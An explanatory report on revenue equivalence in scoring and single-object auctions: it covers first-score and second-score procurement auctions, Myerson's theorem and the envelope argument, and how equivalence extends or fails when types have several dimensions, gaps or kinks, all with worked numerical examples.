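# Revenue equivalence in first-score and second-score auctions, and what it implies about bidders' strategies

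## How auctions on price and quality work

In a procurement auction, several sellers compete to supply one thing a buyer wants, such as a bridge or a software system. In the simplest kind, the cheapest offer wins. A scoring auction lets sellers compete on quality as well. Each seller offers a price and a quality level, the buyer converts each offer into a score using a formula published in advance, and the best score wins. The two main formats differ in what the winner must then do. In a first-score auction, the winner must deliver exactly what it offered, while in a second-score auction it need only match the runner-up's score. Revenue equivalence is the finding that auctions with different payment rules can give the buyer and the bidders the same results on average. For scoring auctions, this holds in some cases but not others, and where it holds, economists can use it to work out how sellers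 bid.

The OECD puts public procurement at 12.7% of GDP across its member countries in 2023. According to ECOS's *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026), a press release from an environmental coalition, European Union rules have long let more than 60% of public contracts go to the cheapest offer. The Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *NGOs, trade unions, social economy organisations and progressive businesses welcome progress* (2026) describes a law, proposed by the European Commission in September 2026, that would set a minimum weight of 30% for quality in awards by "best price-quality ratio".

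Scoring auctions are routine elsewhere. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) reports that by 2003 about 38 American states used "A+B bidding" for large, urgent highway projects. "A" is the contractor's price, and "B" is the number of days the work will take, weighted by what a day of roadworks costs drivers. In Japan, more than 98% of the infrastructure ministry's construction projects went through scoring auctions in fiscal year 2014, according to *Theory, Identification, and Estimation for Scoring Auctions* (Hanazono, Hirose and colleagues, 2016).

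### Scoring rules

The published formula is called the scoring rule. The score must improve with higher quality and worsen with a higher price, but the buyer can choose among many rules that meet these conditions. This report discusses three families of them.

A quasilinear rule scores a bid as the value of its quality minus its price, so each extra dollar on the price lowers the score by one point, whatever quality the seller offers. A+B bidding uses a quasilinear rule. Hanazono, Hirose and colleagues list Delaware, Idaho, Oregon, Massachusetts, Utah and Virginia among the states whose transport departments use such rules.

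A price-per-quality rule divides each bid's price by its quality, and the bid with the lowest ratio wins. Alaska, Colorado, Florida, Michigan, North Carolina and South Dakota use it for roads. Australia's health department and most public buyers in Japan also use it, according to *Beyond Quasilinearity* (Hanazono, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2024).

Under a quality-discount rule, the buyer multiplies each bid's price by a constant minus the bid's quality, and the bid with the lowest result wins. Feffer (2024), in *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs*, sees no natural government objective behind this formula, but he thinks sellers can understand it easily enough because the buyer ranks bids on price and gives a bigger discount for higher quality.

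The choice of scoring rule can decide who wins, for example when offer A has quality 10 at a price of 6 and offer B has quality 7 at a price of 4.

| Rule | Score | Offer A | Offer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasilinear | quality − price | 4 | 3 | A (highest) |
| Price-per-quality | price ÷ quality | 0.60 | 0.57 | B (lowest) |
| Quality-discount, constant 12 | price × (12 − quality) | 12 | 20 | A (lowest) |

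If the buyer had set the constant in the last row at 20 instead of 12, B would have won there too, by 52 to 60.

Who wins the contract depends only on how the scores rank the offers. A buyer could take the logarithm of every price-per-quality ratio, or flip its sign so that high scores win, and the same seller would win with the same contract. But no such change turns a price-per-quality rule into a quasilinear one, so the two kinds of rule can rank offers differently. The buyer must also stick to the formula after seeing the offers. Asker and Cantillon point out that this is easier for public bodies, since the call for tenders usually binds them legally, and that since 2004 European law has required authorities that weigh more than price to publish their weights beforehand.

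### First-score and second-score

*Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) introduced both formats. If the rule scores the two offers above as quality minus price, A wins under either format, with a score of 4 against 3.

In a first-score auction, A delivers quality 10 and receives 6. In a second-score auction, A may choose any combination of quality and price that scores 3, such as quality 10 at a price of 7, quality 12 at 9, or B's offer of quality 7 at 4. The best choice for A depends on its costs.

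The comparison uses the same two offers in both formats only to show how the rules work. Real sellers would make different offers in each, because the formats reward different bids.

### What a seller knows

A seller knows its own costs but not its rivals'. Everything that it privately knows and that affects its payoff makes up its type. In Feffer's model a type consists of two numbers, a marginal cost *m* and a fixed cost *f*, and supplying quality *q* costs

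*m* · *q*^η + *f*.

The exponent η, which is at least 1 and the same for all sellers, determines how steeply costs rise with quality. The seller's effort is *q*^η, the quantity that *m* multiplies.

If η is 2, offer A might come from a firm with *m* = 0.05 and *f* = 1. Quality 10 then takes an effort of 100 and costs 5 + 1 = 6. Offer B might come from a firm with *m* = 1/14 and *f* = 0.5, for which quality 7 takes an effort of 49 and costs 3.5 + 0.5 = 4. Firm B is the cheaper supplier below a quality of about 4.8, and firm A is cheaper above it. Asker and Cantillon built their model around this possibility, which a single number for each seller's efficiency cannot represent.

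Given its costs, A delivers quality 10 at a price of 7 in the second-score auction, for a profit of 1. It would make 0.8 at quality 12 and price 9, and only 0.55 at quality 7 and price 4.

The standard model also assumes that each seller's type is drawn independently from the same probability distribution, which every seller knows. Firm A cannot see firm B's costs, but it knows how likely each possible pair of cost numbers for B is, and it cannot learn anything more about B's costs from its own.

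A strategy is then a plan that names a bid for every type a seller might turn out to have. An equilibrium (in full, a Bayes-Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies in which each type's bid is the best one for it, given the distribution of rivals' types and the way those rivals bid. In a first-score auction, "best" means the offer that maximises

(chance of winning) × (price − cost).

A higher price raises a firm's profit if it wins but lowers its chance of winning. If firm A offers quality 10 at its cost of 6, it has a good chance of winning but earns no profit. If it asks for 9, it earns 3 if it wins, but its score drops to 1 and many rivals will beat it. A's best price depends on how its rivals bid, and their best bids depend in turn on A's.

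### Why theorists study a format that buyers hardly use

Almost all public buyers that score offers use the first-score format. Sano and Tsuruoka (2026), in *Uncertain Quality Evaluation in Procurement Auctions*, know of no second-score auction in public procurement, and Feffer writes that second-score auctions are far rarer than first-score ones.

Variants of the second-score auction are used in practice. Sano and Tsuruoka study one in which the winner must deliver the quality it promised and only the price adjusts, and they equate it with the generalised second-price auction that search engines often use to sell advertising space. In the example, this version gives the same result, quality 10 at a price of 7. Companies that buy online often run an ascending auction instead. In the scoring version that Asker and Cantillon describe, the buyer keeps raising the score that sellers must meet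 until only one seller is left. That seller must then meet the score at which its last rival dropped out, which is much the same as matching the runner-up.

Theorists are interested in second-score auctions mainly because bidding in them is easy to analyse. Each type has a break-even contract, the best-scoring contract that it can deliver without making a loss. Of the contracts whose price equals the type's cost, this is the one with the highest score. If the score is quality minus price, firm A's break-even contract is quality 10 at a price of 6, which scores 4, and firm B's is quality 7 at a price of 4, which scores 3. These are the contracts the two firms offered in the example.

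A firm's break-even contract depends on the scoring rule. Under price-per-quality, it is the contract that minimizes the firm's average cost per unit of quality. Firm A's has a quality of about 4.5 and a price of 2, a ratio of 0.45. Firm B's has a quality of about 2.6 and a price of 1, a ratio of 0.38. B's ratio is lower, so B is now the stronger firm.

In a second-score auction, a seller can do no better than to bid its break-even contract, whatever its rivals do. Its bid determines only whether it wins, because the best rival bid sets the score it must then deliver. Suppose firm A, whose break-even score is 4, bids a score of 5. This changes nothing unless the best rival score falls between 4 and 5. If that score is 4.5, A wins and has to deliver a contract that scores 4.5. The best it can do is quality 10 at a price of 5.5, a loss of 0.5. Now suppose A bids a score of 2. If the best rival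 scores 3, A loses a contract on which it would have made 1. Any departure from the break-even score either makes no difference or leaves the seller worse off, so economists call break-even bidding a (weakly) dominant strategy.

The argument holds for any distribution of types, even if the rivals don't bid sensibly. Hanazono, Hirose and colleagues prove the result for a broad class of scoring rules, not just quasilinear ones, and for types with any number of dimensions. Sano and Tsuruoka show that, in their version of the format, it also holds when the buyer makes random errors in assessing quality.

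None of this applies to the first-score auction, where a seller that bids its break-even contract earns zero if it wins. To make a profit, it has to ask for more than its costs, and how much more depends on its beliefs about the other sellers.

### Expectations and single results

In any one auction, firm A either loses or wins and delivers some quality at some price. A's interim outcome is what it expects before the auction, when it knows its own type but only the distribution of its rivals' types. This outcome consists of A's chance of winning, its expected effort and its expected payment, with a loss counting as zero effort and zero payment.

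Suppose there are two bidders, a bid's score is its quality minus its price, and break-even scores are spread evenly between 0 and 6. In the second-score auction, firm A, with a break-even score of 4, wins whenever its rival's score is below 4, which happens two times in three. When A wins, its rival's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4 and averages 2, so A delivers quality 10 at a price between 6 and 10, averaging 8. A's interim outcome is a two-thirds chance of winning, an expected effort of about 67 (two thirds of 100) and an expected payment of about 5.33 (two thirds of 8). After an expected cost of 4, its expected profit is about 1.33.

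Now suppose A enters a first-score auction, offers quality 10 at a price of 8, and again wins two times in three. Its chance of winning, expected effort and expected payment are the same as before. The payments in individual auctions differ, but the differences cancel out on average. Against a rival with a break-even score of 3, A receives 7 in the second-score auction and 8 in the first-score auction. Against a rival with a break-even score of 1, it receives 9 in the second-score auction and 8 in the first-score auction.

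So far we have only assumed the price of 8, but under certain conditions we could derive it. A's interim outcome in the second-score auction follows directly from break-even bidding and the distribution of types. Suppose a theorem guaranteed that the first-score auction gives A the same interim outcome, and that A offers one fixed price there. That price would have to be 8, because no other price yields an expected payment of 5.33 from a two-thirds chance of winning. We would then know A's first-score bid without having to work out how the bidders respond to their guesses about one another. It remains to establish when the two formats give a bidder the same expectations, and how much that tells us about how it bids.

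## The theorem with one private number, and how it yields bids

Economists first worked out when different auction formats give bidders the same expected payoffs by studying a simpler setting than a scoring auction. A seller offers one object, several buyers bid money for it, and the highest bid wins. A buyer's type is a single number *v*, its value, which is the most it would pay for the object. In procurement, the bidders are sellers and the lowest price wins, but the reasoning is the same.

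In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest losing bid. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its own bid, much as every entrant in a design contest does the work but only one gets the prize.

Bidders are more cautious when they must pay what they bid, and more cautious still when they must pay even if they lose. If they bid the same amounts under all three rules, the seller would earn most from the all-pay auction and least from the second-price auction. But under certain conditions, as Engelbrecht-Wiggans (1988) puts it in *Revenue Equivalence in Multi-Object Auctions*, the differences in bidding offset the differences in the rules.

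### From Vickrey's example to a general theorem

Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) compared the ascending auction with the Dutch auction, in which the auctioneer lowers the price until somebody accepts it. He saw that a Dutch auction is in effect a first-price auction, because each bidder must choose a price without knowing what the others have chosen. He proposed the second-price auction as a sealed-bid counterpart to the ascending auction. Stamp dealers had run such auctions by post as early as 1893, according to *Revenue Variance Minimization*, by Bojko, McAfee and colleagues. In a second-price auction, bidding one's full value is a dominant strategy for the same reason that break-even bidding is dominant in a second-score auction.

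Vickrey then considered *N* bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the first-price auction, each bids (*N* − 1)/*N* times its value. The average price is (*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1) in both formats, which is 1/3 with two bidders and 2/3 with five. Vickrey calculated the two averages separately, so his example did not explain why they agree.

The general explanation came twenty years later, in two papers on how a seller should design an auction to earn the most. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, stated it as a corollary and named it the Revenue-Equivalence Theorem. Riley and Samuelson independently published much the same result that year in *Optimal Auctions*, with a shorter proof for a narrower class of auctions.

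The theorem concerns the sale of one object to risk-neutral bidders, who care only about their average gain in money. Each bidder knows its own value for the object, and the values are statistically independent. In equilibrium, a bidder's expected payment, given its value, depends only on the allocation rule, which determines who wins for each combination of values, and on the expected payoff of a bidder with the lowest possible value. If both are the same in two auctions, a bidder with any given value expects to pay the same amount in each, and the seller expects the same revenue.

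### Why the payment rule drops out

Take one bidder and suppose that its rivals follow their equilibrium strategies. Let *x*(*v*) be its chance of winning when its value is *v* and it bids as its own strategy prescribes, and let *p*(*v*) be its expected payment. Its expected payoff is

*U*(*v*) = *v* · *x*(*v*) − *p*(*v*).

The bidder could also copy the bid that it would have made with some other value *z*. It would then win with probability *x*(*z*) and pay *p*(*z*) on average. Here the proof relies on independence: a bidder's own value tells it nothing about its rivals' values, so a given bid has the same chance of winning whatever the value of the bidder who makes it. Copying type *z* therefore earns *v* · *x*(*z*) − *p*(*z*). In equilibrium no such copying can pay, so

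*U*(*v*) = the maximum over *z* of [*v* · *x*(*z*) − *p*(*z*)].

A bidder with value 0.7 could copy the bid of a bidder with value 0.6. It would win equally often and pay the same, but each win would be worth 0.1 more to it, so its payoff must exceed the 0.6 bidder's by at least 0.1 · *x*(0.6). If the 0.6 bidder instead copied the 0.7 bidder, its payoff would be 0.1 · *x*(0.7) below the 0.7 bidder's. Copying can't improve on its own bid, so the actual gap is at most 0.1 · *x*(0.7). If each bidder's chance of winning equals its value, the gap is between 0.06 and 0.07.

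Myerson's proof applies these two bounds to types closer and closer together. The bounds converge, so the slope of *U* at *v* is *x*(*v*), the chance of winning. The bounds also imply that a higher type is at least as likely to win as a lower one.

Economists call this an envelope argument. Suppose a bidder's value rises by one cent. If the bidder keeps the same bid, it wins as often and pays as much as before, so its expected payoff rises by one cent times its chance of winning. It may also want to raise its bid a little, but the old bid was already the best one, and a small move away from the best bid has almost no effect on the payoff. The adjustment therefore adds nothing to the rate at which the expected payoff rises with value.

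Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021) make the same point geometrically in *Learning in repeated auctions*. For each fixed *z*, the payoff from copying type *z* is a straight line in *v*, with slope *x*(*z*). The curve *U* is the upper edge of all these lines, and at *v* it touches the line for *z* = *v*.

Adding up the slopes from 0, the lowest possible value, to *v* gives the payoff:

*U*(*v*) = *U*(0) + ∫₀ᵛ *x*(*z*) d*z*.

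Since the payoff is also *v* · *x*(*v*) − *p*(*v*), the expected payment must be

*p*(*v*) = *v* · *x*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *x*(*z*) d*z* − *U*(0).

The textbook chapter *Equilibrium* (Hartline, 2013) proves the formula with pictures as well as calculus. The picture shows the chance of winning, *x*(*v*), as a curve that rises with the bidder's value, *v*. The area of the rectangle with width *v* and height *x*(*v*) is the expected value of what the bidder wins. If the lowest type earns nothing, the part of the rectangle under the curve is the bidder's expected profit, and the part above the curve is its expected payment.

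The right-hand side of the formula does not include the payment rule or anyone's bid. As Hartline stresses, the formula holds in any equilibrium, even if the auction runs over many rounds or makes losers pay. A change in the payment rule can alter expected payments only if it changes who wins or what the lowest type earns.

### Working backwards to the bids

Riley and Samuelson note that the bidding strategy is easy to recover afterwards, although the derivation doesn't use it explicitly. If, in equilibrium, all bidders use the same strategy and bid more when their values are higher, the bidder with the highest value wins the object, which determines *x*. The formula then gives the expected payment. The auction format's rule links that payment to the bid, which leaves one equation with one unknown.

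Take two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Type *v* wins when its rival's value is below *v*, which happens with probability *v*, so *x*(*v*) = *v*. Type 0 never wins, and under the three rules described above it bids zero and pays nothing, so *U*(0) = 0. The expected payment is then

*p*(*v*) = *v*² − *v*²/2 = *v*²/2.

For type 0.6 this comes to 0.18, and its expected profit is also 0.18.

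In the first-price auction, type *v* pays its bid *b* when it wins, which happens with probability *v*. Its expected payment is *v* · *b*, and setting this equal to *v*²/2 gives *b* = *v*/2. In the all-pay auction, it always pays its bid, so the bid must be *v*²/2. In the second-price auction, we already know that each bidder bids its full value, so we can calculate the expected payment directly and check it against the formula. Type 0.6 wins 60% of the time, and when it wins, its rival's value averages 0.3, so it pays 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 on average, which equals 0.6²/2.

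The method also works for much stranger rules. Riley and Samuelson describe a "sad loser" auction, in which the winner gets the object but only the loser pays its bid. Their version includes an entry fee. Without it, type *v* pays its bid with probability 1 − *v*, so the bid must be *v*²/(2(1 − *v*)). This grows without limit as *v* approaches 1, because a bidder that is almost sure to win is unlikely to have to pay its bid.

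| Format | Bid of type *v* | Bid of type 0.6 | What type 0.6 pays | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | *v* | 0.60 | 0.30 on average, if it wins (60%) | 0.18 |
| First-price | *v*/2 | 0.30 | 0.30, if it wins (60%) | 0.18 |
| All-pay | *v*²/2 | 0.18 | 0.18, always | 0.18 |
| Sad loser, no fee | *v*²/(2(1 − *v*)) | 0.45 | 0.45, if it loses (40%) | 0.18 |

The average of *v*²/2 over all values from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so the two bidders together pay 1/3 on average. Bojko and colleagues use the first three formats in the table to show that auctions with equal average revenue can bring in very different amounts in a single sale. If the two values are 0.6 and 0.1, for example, the second-price auction brings in 0.10, the first-price auction 0.30 and the all-pay auction about 0.19.

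So far these bids are only candidates. The payment formula follows from the requirement that no type gains by copying another, and Nedelec and colleagues note that it yields necessary conditions for an equilibrium of the assumed kind. One still has to confirm that the bids rise with value, as the calculation assumed, and all the bids in the table do. If *b* had fallen over some range of values, the bidder with the highest value would not always have won, and *x*(*v*) = *v* would have been wrong.

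We still need to check that no other bid does better, which Hartline does directly for the first-price auction. If the rival bids half its value, a bid of *b* (up to 0.5) wins with probability 2*b*. The expected payoff is then 2*b*(*v* − *b*), which is highest at *b* = *v*/2. For example, a bidder with *v* = 0.6 earns 0.16 on average by bidding 0.2, 0.18 by bidding 0.3 and 0.16 by bidding 0.4.

The same check works for the other formats in the table, because copying type *z* earns *v* · *z* − *z*²/2 in each of them, and this is highest when *z* = *v*. In the first-price and all-pay auctions, a bidder could also bid more than any type is supposed to bid, but this would only raise its payment, since type 1's bid already wins for certain.

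### How to read the first-price bid

When a bidder of type 0.6 wins the second-price auction, it pays its rival's value, which averages 0.3. In the first-price auction it wins equally often and must have the same expected payment overall, so its payment per win must also be 0.3. The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, so a bidder of type 0.6 bids 0.3.

The same argument works for any number of bidders and any common distribution of values. A first-price bidder bids the expected value of its strongest rival, given that this rival is weaker than the bidder itself:

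*b*(*v*) = E[*Y* | *Y* < *v*],

where *Y* is the highest of the rivals' values. The condition *Y* < *v* is there because a bidder whose strongest rival has a higher value loses, and so pays nothing in either format.

In Riley and Samuelson's version of the formula, the bid is the bidder's value minus a margin. With *n* bidders and a probability *F*(*z*) that any one value is below *z*, the bid is

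*b*(*v*) = *v* − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*z* / *F*(*v*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The margin shrinks as the number of bidders grows, because the best of many weaker rivals is likely to be only slightly weaker. With evenly spread values, a bidder of type 0.6 bids 0.30 against one rival, 0.45 against three and 0.54 against nine.

The first-price bid also depends on the distribution of values. Suppose there are two bidders and high values are more common, so that the chance of a value below *z* is *z*² instead of *z*. The average value of a rival whose value is below 0.6 is then 0.4, so a bidder with value 0.6 raises its first-price bid from 0.3 to 0.4. In the second-price auction it would still bid 0.6.

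The equilibrium bid equals the conditional average value of a weaker rival, but bidders need not reason about that average. They could arrive at the bid in some other way, for instance by trial and error.

### The two premises

The theorem equates two auctions only if they have the same allocation rule and the same payoff for the lowest type. In an example from Riley and Samuelson, the same two bidders have values evenly spread from 0 to 1, but the seller refuses any bid below 1/2. Bidders with values under 1/2 then stay out, and the object goes unsold a quarter of the time. In the first-price auction, the bids of those who remain rise from *v*/2 to *v*/2 + 1/(8*v*), so type 0.6 bids about 0.51 instead of 0.30. Average revenue rises 25%, from 1/3 to 5/12. The two first-price auctions earn different amounts because they don't always allocate the object in the same way.

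Other auctions that exclude the same types also earn 5/12. For example, the seller could replace the minimum bid with an entry fee of 1/4 per bidder. A bidder of type 0.6 would then pay the fee and bid only about 0.09, for an expected payment of 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.09, or about 0.305. With the minimum bid, its expected payment is 0.6 × 0.51, which is also about 0.305. Riley and Samuelson construct a "Santa Claus" auction with the same revenue, in which the seller gives every entrant a sum that increases with its bid. Bidders then bid their full values, and the winner's higher payment offsets, on average, what the seller gives away.

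The equality does not hold for a "matching" auction, in which the first buyer names a price of at least 1/2 and the second buyer may take the object at that price. Riley and Samuelson mention house sales in which the tenant has the right to match any other offer. The first buyer's best offer is 1/2 whenever its value is at least 1/2, and the second buyer accepts if its own value is above 1/2. The object can therefore go to the buyer with the lower value. Revenue is 3/8, a tenth less than the 5/12 from the auction with a minimum bid, although both auctions exclude the same pairs of values from trade.

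To see how the lowest type matters, suppose there is no minimum bid and the winner pays its bid, but the seller also pays the loser the loser's own bid. Type *v* pays *b* with probability *v* and receives *b* with probability 1 − *v*, so its expected payment is (2*v* − 1) · *b*. By the payment formula, this must equal *v*²/2 − *U*(0). At *v* = 1/2 the expected payment is zero whatever the bid, so *U*(0) must be 1/8. Solving for the bid gives *b* = *v*/4 + 1/8.

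These bids rise with value, so the bidder with the higher value still wins, as in an ordinary first-price auction. But type 0 now bids 1/8, always loses and collects 1/8. Every other type also earns 1/8 more than in the ordinary auction. The seller's average revenue falls by twice that amount, from 1/3 to 1/12.

First-price and second-price auctions easily satisfy the theorem's premises when all bidders draw their values from the same distribution and use the same increasing strategy. The bidder with the highest value then wins in both formats, and the lowest type earns nothing. Revenue equivalence can fail when bidders draw from different distributions, because a bidder with a lower value may win the first-price auction. It also fails when bidders are risk-averse, because a bidder's payoff is then no longer just their expected value minus their expected payment.

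### From buyers to contractors

The theorem also applies to contractors who compete on price alone. Suppose two contractors each have a private cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lower price wins. Expected profit falls as cost rises, at a rate equal to the chance of winning, and the contractor with the highest possible cost takes the place of the lowest type. In a first-price auction, each contractor asks for the expected cost of its rival, given that the rival's cost is higher than its own. A contractor with a cost of 0.4 therefore asks for 0.7, halfway between 0.4 and 1. It wins 60% of the time and earns 0.3 per win, for an expected profit of 0.18, the same as a buyer with a value of 0.6.

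Firm A's offer in the scoring example follows the same pattern. Quality 10 at a price of 8 scores 2, which is the average break-even score of a rival weaker than A. But the theorem does not yet justify this price, because A's type consists of two numbers. Engelbrecht-Wiggans notes that the standard results also assume a bidder has only two possible outcomes, winning and losing. The winner of a scoring auction may deliver any of several quality levels, and the cost of each depends on both numbers.

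## The theorem when private information has several dimensions

The copying argument also works for a seller with a marginal cost *m* and a fixed cost *f*, as long as its costs are independent of its rivals' costs. But the seller's payoff now has two slopes, one for each cost, and each slope restricts the other.

### A payoff with two slopes

In equilibrium, let *X*(*m*, *f*) be the seller's chance of winning, *Y*(*m*, *f*) its expected effort and *T*(*m*, *f*) its expected payment. A seller that copies type (*m*′, *f*′) gets that type's interim outcome but bears its own costs, and it incurs the fixed cost only if it wins. Since no copying can pay in equilibrium, its expected payoff is

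*U*(*m*, *f*) = the maximum over (*m*′, *f*′) of [*T*(*m*′, *f*′) − *m* · *Y*(*m*′, *f*′) − *f* · *X*(*m*′, *f*′)].

Picture a map of all types, with *m* running east and *f* running north, and the payoff as height above the map. For any one copied type, the expression in brackets is a flat, tilted plane. The payoff *U* is the height of the highest plane at each point, so it forms a convex surface, which can curve like a bowl but never like a dome. At each type's own position, the surface touches the plane for that type's own outcome and has the same slopes:

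∂*U*/∂*f* = −*X*(*m*, *f*) and ∂*U*/∂*m* = −*Y*(*m*, *f*).

By the envelope argument, a seller whose fixed cost rises by one cent loses one cent times *X*, its chance of winning. If its marginal cost rises slightly, it loses that increase times *Y*, its expected effort. The surface may have creases where its slopes are undefined, but a type drawn from a smooth distribution has zero chance of lying on one. Convexity also means that *X* cannot rise with the fixed cost and *Y* cannot rise with the marginal cost, just as a buyer with a higher value was at least as likely to win.

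The formula uses effort instead of quality because expected cost depends on the average of *q*^η, which average quality does not determine. Measured in effort, the payoff is linear in *m* and *f*. In *Convex Choice*, Kartik and Kleiner (2025) give a reason why theorists so often assume linear payoffs when private information has several dimensions. They study preferences for which the types that choose a given option always form a convex set, and they link this property to whether checking only small misreports is enough to rule out every profitable one. For an agent choosing among lotteries, a closely related condition is satisfied only by linear payoffs and by preferences that vary in a single dimension.

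The running example shows both slopes. With a score of quality minus price and η = 2, a seller's break-even quality is 1/(2*m*) and its break-even score is *s* = 1/(4*m*) − *f*. Suppose again that the rival's break-even score is spread evenly between 0 and 6. In the second-score auction, the seller then wins with probability *s*/6 and earns *s*/2 per win on average, so

*U*(*m*, *f*) = *s*²/12 = (1/(4*m*) − *f*)²/12.

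For firm A, with *m* = 0.05 and *f* = 1, this is 16/12, the 1.33 found earlier. The slope in *f* is −*s*/6, or −2/3, which is the negative of A's chance of winning. The slope in *m* is −(*s*/6) · 1/(4*m*²), or about −67, which is the negative of A's expected effort.

### The same payoff along every path

With one private number, the payoff formula added up slopes from the lowest type to the bidder's own. Many paths connect one type to another when there are two private numbers. Firm B, with *m* = 1/14 and *f* = 0.5, has an expected payoff of 0.75. A path from B to A can change either the fixed cost or the marginal cost first.

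| Route from B to A | First change in payoff | Second change in payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise *f* to 1, then lower *m* to 0.05 | −0.2292 | +0.8125 | +0.5833 |
| Lower *m* to 0.05, then raise *f* to 1 | +0.9375 | −0.3542 | +0.5833 |

The totals agree because both routes climb the same surface between the same two points. For any smooth path of types,

*U*(end) = *U*(start) − ∫ (*Y* d*m* + *X* d*f*).

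If another auction has the same *X* and *Y* for every type, the integral is the same, so every type's payoff differs between the two auctions by the same constant. The expected payment is *U* + *mY* + *fX*, so it differs by that constant too. If some type earns zero in both auctions, the constant is zero and the expected payments are equal.

In the terms of *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), revenue equivalence holds when all convex functions with the given slopes are the same up to a constant. *Convex Potentials with an Application to Mechanism Design* (Krishna and Maenner, 2001) proved that it holds if the types form a convex set and each outcome's value is a convex function of the type. Milgrom and Segal (2002) derived a version from a general envelope theorem. With several dimensions, their version requires that smooth paths connect the types and that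 the value of each outcome changes smoothly along them, at a bounded rate. Both descriptions come from *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence* (Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues, 2009), which traces the smooth-path condition to Holmström's 1979 work on efficient allocations.

A path could run along a crease in the payoff surface, where the slope in some directions is undefined at every point. Carbajal and Ely (2013), in *Mechanism design without revenue equivalence*, show that the integral is still valid on a straight path, because it depends only on the slope along the path, which exists almost everywhere.

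### Gaps between types

If there are finitely many types, no path connects them, and the buyer can pay different amounts in auctions with the same winners and qualities. Suppose there are two sellers, each equally likely to have firm A's costs or firm B's. The buyer lets each seller choose between quality 7 at a price of 4 and quality 10 at a price of *P*. A seller that chooses quality 10 beats one that chooses quality 7, and a coin toss settles ties.

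The buyer wants A-types to choose quality 10 and B-types to choose quality 7. If they do, an A-type wins three times in four and a B-type one time in four. An A-type that switched to quality 7 would win only one time in four, at a cost of 3.45, for an expected profit of about 0.14. It therefore has no reason to switch if 0.75 · (*P* − 6) is at least 0.14, where *P* is the price for quality 10. This requires *P* to be about 6.18 or more. A B-type earns nothing on quality 7, and quality 10 would cost it 7.64, so it has no reason to switch as long as *P* is at most 7.64.

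Any price between 6.18 and 7.64 thus produces the same *X* and *Y* for both types, and B-types always earn zero. But an A-type's expected profit ranges from 0.14 to 1.23, depending on the price. The second-score auction, with a score of quality minus price, has the same winners and qualities and gives an A-type 0.50, compared with 0.75 under a menu with *P* = 7.

In *Extremal Incentive Compatible Transfers*, Kos and Messner (2008) derive the highest and lowest payments that can support a given allocation once one type's payment is fixed. Their formulas apply to any set of types, and revenue equivalence holds exactly when the highest and lowest payments are equal. In the example, the lowest price leaves A-types indifferent about copying B-types, and the highest leaves B-types indifferent about copying A-types.

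An A-type's expected payment runs from 4.64 to 5.73. The two types' expected costs add up to 5.50 when each has its own interim outcome, and would add up to about 6.59 if they swapped outcomes. The difference, 1.09, equals the width of the payment range.

The same calculation works for longer chains of types, in which each type takes the next one's outcome and the last takes the first one's. Rochet showed in 1987 that some payment rule can support an allocation exactly when no such rotation would make the participants better off in total. Heydenreich and colleagues showed that the payment rule is unique up to a constant exactly when, for any two types, there is a chain from one to the other and back along which the rotation lowers the participants' total payoff by an arbitrarily small amount or not at all.

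This explains why filling the gaps restores equivalence. In the earlier example, buyers have a single private value and win with probability equal to that value, and type 0 gets a payoff of zero. If values come in steps of 0.1, swapping the outcomes of two neighbouring types lowers their combined payoff by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Ten such swaps connect type 0 to type 1, so the payoff of type 1 can lie anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. With steps of 0.01, there are a hundred swaps, each lowering the combined payoff by 0.0001, and the range shrinks to between 0.495 and 0.505. With a continuum of values, the payoff must be 0.5.

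Heydenreich and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that a connected set of types is enough for revenue equivalence when there are finitely many outcomes and the value of each varies continuously with the type. They extend the result to countably infinite sets of outcomes, provided a small change in type has a uniformly small effect on the values of all outcomes. Where the set of types has gaps, a seller can exploit the freedom they leave in setting payments. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (2025) uses the connected parts of the type set to describe the efficient mechanism that raises the most revenue.

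### Kinks in what an outcome is worth

Equivalence can also fail when the set of types has no gaps. In an example from Carbajal and Ely, a buyer's type θ is a number between 0 and 1. Each unit of a good is worth θ to the buyer up to a quantity of θ, and each further unit reduces the buyer's payoff by θ. The efficient quantity is therefore θ, where the buyer's payoff has a kink.

The seller can give every buyer its efficient quantity for free or charge type θ a price of θ²/2 for it, and no buyer gains by lying in either case. Under the second mechanism, a buyer of type 0.6 gets a value of 0.36 and pays 0.18, for a payoff of 0.18. Claiming to be type 0.5 would give it 0.175, and claiming to be type 0.7 would give it 0.055. Both mechanisms assign the same quantities and charge type 0 nothing, but only the second earns revenue. Swapping the outcomes of two neighbouring types lowers their total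 value by an amount roughly proportional to the distance between them, so the total loss along a chain of swaps does not shrink to zero as the swaps get smaller.

Most types would normally not sit exactly at a kink, but Carbajal and Ely argue that the example is still relevant because the designer chooses the allocation and often has good reason to put many types there. They study buyers who dislike falling short of a reference quantity more than they like exceeding it. The revenue-maximising seller gives a whole range of these buyers exactly their reference quantity, and expects to earn more than it would from buyers without this loss aversion. They also consider a planner who must choose a location for a public facility. The usual payment rules for efficient choices cannot balance the budget there, but the freedom created by kinks allows an efficient rule with no payments.

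Even when the payoff is not unique, Carbajal and Ely obtain upper and lower bounds on it that depend only on the allocation. In the example with θ, the bound on the difference between two payoffs is θ², while the payoffs in the two mechanisms above differ by θ²/2. Kos and Messner show that such bounds can be very loose. In their own example, two payment rules can differ by at most 2*v* for type *v*, but Carbajal and Ely's method gives a bound of 2*kv*, where the parameter *k* can be any number above 1. However, the method's bounds are integrals, and calculating them is usually easier than searching over all chains of types.

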